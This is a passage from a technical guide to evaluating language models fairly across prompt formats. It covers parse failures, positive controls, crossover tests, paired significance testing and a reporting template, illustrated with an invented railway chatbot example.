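> Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) = highest A − lowest A
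>
> Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) = highest P − lowest P

Mehta tested four models on seven question-answering tasks, including ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, with 200 questions per task and five runs of each question. The five wrappers asked for:

- the answer alone
- a JSON object, a standard form of structured data, with no other formatting
- labelled fields
- labelled fields between begin and end markers
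- some reasoning followed by a final answer line.

The table shows the average of each measure over the seven tasks.

| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's scores with its best and worst wrappers differed by 76 percentage points on average. With the JSON wrapper, 85.3% of its outputs began with a code fence, a row of symbols that tells software to display the text as code. The parser could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and only 0.7% of all outputs were correct. Random guessing would do far better on multiple-choice questions, so a score this low is a sign of a parse failure. Measuring accuracy on only the readable outputs would also have been misleading, because it was about 25%, while Phi-4 scored above 75% with the begin and end markers.

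The study shows that a wrapper can greatly lower a score, but it provides weaker evidence about the cause. Mehta found that a 10-point rise in the share of readable answers was associated with about 8 points higher accuracy, after adjusting for model, task and wrapper. But the scoring program counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some link between the two was inevitable. The study also stopped every output after 24 tokens. That leaves little room for reasoning, especially on GSM8K, so some apparent format failures may be answers that were cut off before they were complete.

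FSI is also based on the highest and lowest of five scores, so chance variation makes it positive even when all the wrappers are equally good. Qwen's 0.024 may be mostly due to chance. Qwen was by far the largest model, so the study can't separate the effect of size from other differences. Newer models may have less trouble with JSON. In *ATLAS* (2025), a test of difficult scientific questions, almost every model had a JSON error rate of 0.00%.

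In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues argue that much apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. This may apply to Mehta's study too, because both studies tested Gemma-2-9B. In Hua and colleagues' ARC-Challenge tests, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts with the usual automatic scoring. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points.

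On multiple-choice questions, however, one method scored probabilities and the other scored written answers, so the improvement may come partly from letting the model write. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, gives a cleaner comparison because both methods scored written answers. The automatic method counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference answer was "50 years". With the judge, the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.59 to 0.87.

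An average can stay stable while individual answers change. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 prompts. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the difficult GPQA Diamond questions. The prompts therefore affected many of the GPQA Diamond answers, though the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

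The judge makes mistakes too. Hua and colleagues measured its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, 0.86 on mathematics and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. People agreed with each other only slightly more on NarrativeQA (0.69), so some of those answers were probably ambiguous. The judge's errors matter most when they favour one model, so an evaluator should check a sample of verdicts for each model separately.

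Judges' own outputs can also fail to parse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest judge gave unreadable verdicts 23% of the time. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges that returned valid but empty JSON, which a simple count of parse failures would miss.

A less ambitious option is to have a language model extract the final answer and an ordinary program mark it. *LogicSkills* (2026) tested this kind of extraction on 100 outputs. GPT-4o flagged five extractions as possible errors, and a person reviewed those five and ten others. Of these 15, one was clearly wrong and one was ambiguous, so the extraction was about 98–99% accurate.

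If rescoring the saved outputs raises the score a lot, the parser was the problem. If it doesn't, the format may still have affected what the model wrote. The evaluator then needs new runs, because neither a judge nor an extractor can recover an answer the model never wrote.

### Easy items as positive controls

A positive control is an item so easy that any model able to use the format should pass it. For a safety classifier, the controls could include a question about library opening times and an explicit threat. For a model playing the train passenger, a control could have the assistant ask which day the passenger wants when the stated goal already specifies Sunday. The controls should cover every allowed answer, because otherwise a model that always writes "safe" could pass them all.

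Twenty controls take very little effort to run and will catch a serious failure. If a model passes all 20, its true failure rate on such items is probably below 14%, the 95% upper confidence bound. If it passes all 100 of a larger set, the bound falls to 3%. If the model fails many controls, its score on the real test is a poor measure of its ability.

A model may keep to the format on easy questions and lose it on hard ones, as the small Llama 3 model did, so passing very short controls isn't enough. The evaluator can make some controls from real test items by adding the correct answer to the question. These have the same layout and nearly the same length as the original items but only require the model to copy the answer. If the model passes them but gives unreadable answers to the original items, the difficulty of the task is probably disrupting the format. A second request that asks only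 for the final answer may fix this.

### The crossover test

A crossover test runs every model in its own format and in the other models' formats. It takes more runs than the other checks because it repeats the whole test, but it can show whether a difference between models depends on the format.

It can be hard to tell whether a model scored lower because of the prompt format or because it lacks the ability. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) found that a base model completing text scored 0.116 higher than its chat-trained version answering through a chat interface. Because both the model and the format changed, this comparison alone can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

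Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did vary them separately in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared how well 120 base models and their chat-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer. Each prompt ended with an unfinished JSON object, and they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible decisions. A model won a comparison if its predictions correlated better with what people did.

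| Format | Base-model wins for each chat-trained win |
|---|---|
| Each model in its native format | 9.7 (213 to 22) |
| Both with plain text | 5.0 |
| Both with the chat template | 5.3 |

The base models kept their lead with plain text, so the chat template can't be the main cause of the chat-trained models' losses. They also kept it with the chat template, so they didn't win only because plain text suited them. Most of the lead must therefore come from the models themselves.

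The fall from 9.7 to about 5 suggests that the format contributed something, but it doesn't measure how much. A count of wins doesn't show how large they were, and the researchers excluded pairs that failed their quality checks, so the three rows may cover different pairs. In native formats, only 235 of 480 possible comparisons passed the checks. With all 480 included, the base models still led, but by 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1.

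One of the checks is useful for any test that scores probabilities instead of written answers. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models if either gave the allowed decisions less than 80% of the total probability on average. When they replaced the JSON ending with a plain one such as "Answer:", that share fell from about 90% to below 10%. A program can still compare the probabilities left on the allowed decisions, so the test produces a score even though the model was about to write something else.

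The chat-trained models did better on one-round games, winning 4.1 comparisons for every loss. This works like a positive control because it shows that these models could make useful predictions when the task suited them. All the models had public weights, so the results may not apply to closed ones.

A smaller crossover test had a similar outcome. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tested base and chat-trained Qwen2.5 models both with plain prompts and with the chat template. The template changed how large the differences were, but the chat-trained model came out ahead at every model size in both formats.

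When one model is specialised, the ranking can depend on the prompt format. Suppose a safety classifier scores 82 in its own format and 41 with a written instruction, while a chat model scores 70 in the classifier's format and 78 with the written instruction. Each model leads in the format it expects, so testing both in the same format would not rank them fairly. Each model's best score, 82 for the classifier and 78 for the chat model, is a better guide to its ability.

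### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Score well below random guessing | Parse failures or a wrong label mapping | Count unreadable outputs and check the mapping |
| Correct answers in the text that the program marked wrong | A strict parser | Correct the parser and rescore the saved outputs |
| Outputs that end in mid-sentence | The length limit | Rerun those items with a higher limit |
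| Empty outputs or error messages | A service fault or a content filter | Read the error message and rerun the items |
| Replies as the wrong speaker | A wrong role header or an unclear instruction | Print the full prompt, then try a clearer role |
| Refusals | Safety training | Report them separately and, for a safety test, try a helpful-only version |
| Failed positive controls | A format the model can't use | Run the controls in the native format |
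| Strong and weak models failing the same items | Faulty items | Check the instructions and the answer key by hand |
| A low score in one format only | The format | Run a full crossover test |
| Readable but wrong answers in every format | A missing ability or missing information | Add definitions and worked examples |

Evaluators can reasonably conclude that a model lacks an ability when its outputs are readable, it passes the positive controls, and its score stays low in its native format and at least one other. The failures should be mostly real errors, and clearer definitions, worked examples and a higher length limit shouldn't help much. Another model should do well on the same items with the same scoring; otherwise, the test itself may be at fault.

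An evaluator can work out how much unreadable outputs could matter without explaining each one. If a model gets 12% of the items right and another 5% are unreadable, counting all the unreadable ones as correct would raise its score to 17% at most. This rules out a score of 50% with this setup, but a different setup might change the answers themselves. When the ability is dangerous, the evaluator should therefore also try fine-tuning before concluding that the model lacks it.

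## Comparing scores and reporting the setups

A crossover test produces several scores for each model. The result depends on which scores the evaluator compares and how much of the difference between them could be due to chance.

### Two setups, two winners

In this invented example, a railway company wants to predict whether, after each reply from its chatbot, a customer will ask something else, accept the answer, complain or leave. It is choosing between a general-purpose chat model and a specialised model that was fine-tuned on conversations kept as separate turns. An evaluator tests both models on the same 200 conversations in two setups. The first setup uses a flattened transcript followed by an instruction that defines the four actions. The second keeps the dialogue history and adds a one-line system message that lists the actions without defining them.

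| Model | Appended instruction | Preserved dialogue history |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 48% | 75% |
| General model | 72% | 58% |

The general model leads by 24 points with the appended instruction, and the specialised model leads by 17 points with the preserved history. An evaluator who ran only one setup would have found a large gap without learning that the other setup reverses it. With each model in its better setup, the specialised model scores 75% and the general model 72%, a difference of only three points, or six conversations.

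All four scores need the same scoring rules. NAAIMES advises evaluators to judge outputs in a comparable way, even when prompts are tailored to bring out what each model can do. If the parser accepted "customer leaves" as well as "leave" from only one model, that alone could produce a lead of six conversations.

### Counting the disagreements

Both models answered the same conversations, so the evaluator can compare them item by item. This table counts the conversations, with each model run in its better setup.

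| | General model right | General model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model right | 120 | 30 |
| Specialised model wrong | 24 | 26 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 54 conversations that one model got right and the other got wrong. The other 146 don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of the 54 would be as likely to go to one model as to the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 24:

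> p = 2 × P(at least 30 heads in 54 tosses) ≈ 2 × 0.248 ≈ 0.50

A fair coin would produce a split this uneven about half the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that the specialised model is better. A lopsided split can be convincing with far fewer items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, where one method is right on eight that the other gets wrong, and wrong on one that the other gets right. This eight-to-one split gives a p-value of about 0.04.

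*MameLoshnLM* (2026) used the exact test to compare a Yiddish language model with the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on finding the dictionary forms of words. Pairing the answers makes the test more sensitive because both models are tested on the same easy and hard items. The test only works for answers that are either right or wrong. For scores with many possible values, the Yiddish study used a paired t-test, which uses the difference between the two models' scores on each item.

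The exact test gives p-values that are slightly too high. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half its probability. In the invented example, this lowers the p-value from 0.50 to 0.42, which doesn't change the conclusion. The choice of test matters only for borderline results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a gap of 0.46 points between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049 with the usual approximation, just below the conventional limit of 0.05, and 0.054 with the exact test, just above it.

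Items that aren't independent cause a more serious problem. If the railway tested every reply in each conversation, one unusual customer could produce ten disagreements in the same direction. Kotawala found a similar effect on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where the gap between two models can come mostly from a few subjects. The benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten, and six of the nine once the analysis took subjects into account. The invented test avoids this problem by using one reply from each conversation.

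### Why a p-value of 0.5 doesn't mean a tie

A high p-value isn't evidence that the models are equal, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the specialised model's lead runs from about −4 to 10 points, so the data are compatible with both a modest lead for the general model and a large one for the specialised model. To argue that the two are about equally good, the evaluator would have to set a margin in advance, such as five points either way, and show that the whole interval lies inside it.

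Kotawala gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size:

> N = 2.80² × V / d²

Here d is the gap, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on each item. For right-or-wrong answers, V is the share of items on which the models disagree, minus d². The figure 2.80 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In the example, V is 0.27 − 0.03², or about 0.269, so the evaluator would need about 2,350 conversations to detect a three-point gap. With 200 conversations, the smallest gap the test would detect this reliably is about ten points.

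Many published score gaps are too small to establish with the number of items in the benchmark. Kotawala compared five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks and found that 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few items by this standard. Every comparison with a gap of two points or less had too few, and every comparison with a gap above five points had enough. Pairing the models' answers item by item typically required about half as many items as a formula that treats the two scores as unrelated. Evaluators can pair answers only if they save the result for each item, because the totals don't show where the models disagreed.

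Tests of this kind are still uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The test also assumes that the evaluator chose each model's setup before seeing these results. In the example, the evaluator picked each model's better setup using the same 200 conversations. This biases both scores upwards, because a setup that happened to suit these conversations was more likely to be picked. If a model's two setups were equally good and their errors were independent, reporting the higher score would add about 1.7 points on average.

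The bias is probably tiny, because the setups were 27 points apart for one model and 14 for the other, too far for luck to have decided which was chosen. The bias would matter more if the evaluator had also picked the best of several similar wordings on those conversations. Choosing the setups on a development set avoids it.

### What to average and what to keep apart

An evaluator who tries several wordings has to decide whether to average the results or report each one. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni propose averaging over the versions of a prompt feature when the reported result doesn't name that feature and any version could stand in for any other. If the result does name the feature, as in "two-shot accuracy", the evaluator reports a separate result for each version, because each version measures something different.

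Four paraphrases of the railway's instruction are interchangeable, so the evaluator would average over them. The evaluator would not average over the appended instruction and the preserved history, because the reported results refer to each by name. The evaluator should decide which versions to average before seeing any scores. When in doubt, Li and Ni keep the versions separate, because this only makes the test less sensitive if the versions agree, whereas averaging versions that disagree can produce a false winner.

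Their own tests had two settings, without worked examples and with two, and 16 interchangeable prompts in each. For each pair of models, Li and Ni took the difference in correctness on each question and averaged it over the 16 prompts. They then averaged these differences over all the questions and calculated an interval:

> interval = average gap ± q × standard error

For a single comparison, q would be 1.96. But 15 models make 105 pairs, and two settings double that to 210 intervals. At the usual 95% level, about ten of the 210 would miss the true gap by chance. Li and Ni therefore use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that there is about a 95% chance that all of them cover their true gaps. To find q, they simulate the errors of all 210 intervals together, including the correlations between them, and take the value that the largest error exceeds only 5% of the time. On ARC-Easy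 this gave 3.51. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which ignores the correlations, would have given 3.68 and slightly wider intervals.

Each pair of models then gets one of three verdicts. The table shows how often each verdict occurred among the 270 pairs that Li and Ni compared on four benchmarks.

| Verdict | Condition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | In every setting, the interval excludes zero and the same model leads | 221 |
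| Protocol-dependent | Every interval excludes zero, but different models lead | 16 |
| Refused | At least one interval includes zero | 33 |

A refused pair isn't necessarily a tie. On ARC-Easy, five of the seven refused pairs had a clear leader in one setting but not in the other.

The railway's evaluator can apply the same method. Suppose that with the appended instruction, the general model alone is right on 68 conversations and the specialised model alone on 20. With the preserved history, the specialised model alone is right on 54 and the general model alone on 20. There are two intervals, so q is about 2.24. The specialised model's lead is between −34 and −14 points with the appended instruction and between 8 and 26 points with the preserved history, so the verdict is "protocol-dependent".

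Li and Ni also tried averaging each model's scores across the two settings before comparing the models. This produced a single winner for 15 of the 16 protocol-dependent pairs, including the one where Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B without examples and trailed it with them. When each model leads in one setting, the average favors the model with the larger lead, and with thousands of questions even a small average gap can look certain. Averaging gives no winner only when the two gaps nearly cancel, as a lead of 6.1 points and a deficit of 6.9 would.

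In the railway example, the general model averages 65% over the two setups and the specialised one 61.5%. With 200 conversations, this 3.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations and the same percentages, the gap's 95% interval would run from about 1 to 6 points if the errors in the two setups were unrelated. The evaluator would then declare the general model the winner, although it loses by 17 points in one setup. The average is useful only if the railway expects to use both setups about equally often.

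Comparing models separately in each setting is less sensitive than averaging across settings. In simulations where the same model was truly better in both settings, Li and Ni's method reached the correct verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while averaging found a winner for almost all of them. When the true gaps were very small, Li and Ni's method succeeded for 4.5% of pairs and averaging for 33.3%. But when the true ranking reversed between settings, averaging produced a false overall winner for 64.6% of pairs, while Li and Ni's method never did. When models expect different formats, a reversal is likely enough to justify the loss of sensitivity.

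### When the models can't share their prompts

Li and Ni guarantee their error rate only when every model answers the same questions under the same set of prompts, chosen in advance, with the same scoring. They formatted each prompt with the model's own chat template, so prompts can count as the same even if their special tokens differ. But a flattened transcript and a preserved history differ in much more than special tokens.

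When the evaluator can still run both models in both setups, as in the railway example, the method applies to each setup. Sometimes this isn't possible. For example, a company's interface may not allow prompts that end with an open user header, or a specialised model's format may have no place for label definitions. The evaluator should then mark the missing result as "not possible" rather than entering a zero.

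The guarantee also doesn't cover the comparison between 75% and 72%, because each score comes from a different setup. The McNemar test still works, since it requires only two sets of right and wrong answers to the same items. But it compares two systems, each made up of a model and its setup, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the models.

More items reduce the error due to chance, but they don't reduce any advantage that one model gets from its prompt. Li and Ni showed that such advantages can create false winners even within one format. They split a model's 16 prompts into two random halves and compared the model's scores on the two halves. Their method wrongly found a winner in 3.6% of the splits, and averaging the two settings did so in 18.7%. Prompts in different native formats have less in common than two halves of the same set, so the risk of a false winner may well be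 higher.

Li and Ni note that an evaluator would need either a random sample of prompts from a stated population or an assumed maximum effect to put an upper limit on the effect of the prompts. The second option is easy to apply. If the railway's evaluator thinks that a better prompt could add up to five points to either model's score, the specialised model's three-point lead could range from an eight-point lead to a two-point deficit, even before allowing for chance.

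### What to report

Most published scores come with too little information for anyone to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a minimal rerun. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum output length from 95.6%. When a developer and an outside group both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside groups gave about 17% of them on average.

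Missing details about the setup can affect a score more than the difference between two models does. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because the testers had used different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues also reran public tests and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, the official record for the Pythia model contained only empty outputs, all scored as zero, while their run produced text and a low but positive score. A reader who saw only the official score would have taken the zero for a lack of ability.

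According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practice in this area is only beginning to emerge, but existing guidance agrees on much of what a report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models, covers the prompts and how the evaluators designed them, the sampling settings, and any tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning or resource limits. NAAIMES adds the model version, the provider and the version of the evaluation code. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. NAAIMES also warns that outputs can vary even at temperature 0, so a report should state the number of runs.

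Guidance differs on how much of the prompt search to publish. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) considers it unrealistic to report every prompt and asks researchers to explain how they arrived at the final one, what they changed and how the changes affected the output. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every setting they tried. A report can do both by including a short summary and putting the full record in a file that others can inspect. The summary should cover each model separately. In a survey for *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), some researchers worried that people were fitting their prompts too closely to particular models, and readers can't judge that without knowing which model the evaluator used for tuning.

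The template below combines these points for a comparison across formats. The last column shows it filled in for the railway, with invented details.

| Field | What to give | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Version, provider, dates and harness | Specialised model, version 1.2, on the evaluator's computers; general model, fixed November version, through its developer's interface; same harness for both |
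| Raw rendered prompts | One complete string per model and setup, with special tokens; if hidden, the full request | Appended instruction: one user message with the transcript, the task and four definitions. Preserved history: a system message with the four labels, then the original messages and an open header for the answer. Four files: two complete strings for the specialised model and two full requests for the general model |
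| History policy | What the model sees of earlier turns, in what form, and who wrote them | All earlier turns, untrimmed; replies written by the railway's chatbot |
| Reasoning retention | Whether earlier reasoning goes back to the model, and how | None to return, because neither model wrote the earlier replies; general model's reasoning mode off |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and number of runs | Temperature 0, at most 20 tokens, one run |
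| Parser | Accepted answers and the treatment of everything else | The four labels, ignoring capitals and outer spaces; anything else counts as wrong |
| Tuning effort | Attempts, time and data for each model, and how the evaluator chose the final setup | General model: 12 wordings of the instruction, one day, 60 separate conversations. Specialised model: documented format, unchanged, two hours. Better setup for each chosen on the 200 test conversations |
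| Parse-failure rates | A rate for each model and setup | Specialised: 22% with the appended instruction, 1% with the history. General: 1% and 16% |
| Results per setup | Every score, including the poor ones | Specialised: 48% and 75%. General: 72% and 58% |
| Comparison | The gap, its interval and the test | Each setup: specialised model behind by 14 to 34 points with the instruction, ahead by 8 to 26 with the history. Better setups: ahead by 3 points, interval −4 to 10, exact McNemar p = 0.50 |

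Parse failures help to explain the low scores. If all 44 of the specialised model's unreadable answers to the appended instruction had been correct, it would have scored 70%, still just below the general model's 72%. If all 32 of the general model's unreadable answers with the preserved history had been correct, it would have scored 74%, just below the specialised model's 75%. Parse failures alone can't reverse either ranking, but they could account for most of both gaps.

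A justified conclusion would be:

Which model scored higher on these 200 conversations depended on the setup. The general model led by 24 points with an appended instruction, and the specialised model led by 17 with preserved dialogue history. When each model used its better setup, the specialised model scored 75% and the general model 72%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in this test.

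An overstated one would be:

> The specialised model is better than the general model at predicting what customers will do.

The overstated version presents a lead of six conversations as established and omits the setup in which the specialised model lost by 24 points. It also attributes the result to the model alone, when it depended on both the model and its prompt. If the railway's software can send only flattened transcripts, a manager who relied on the overstated version would buy the model that scored 48%.
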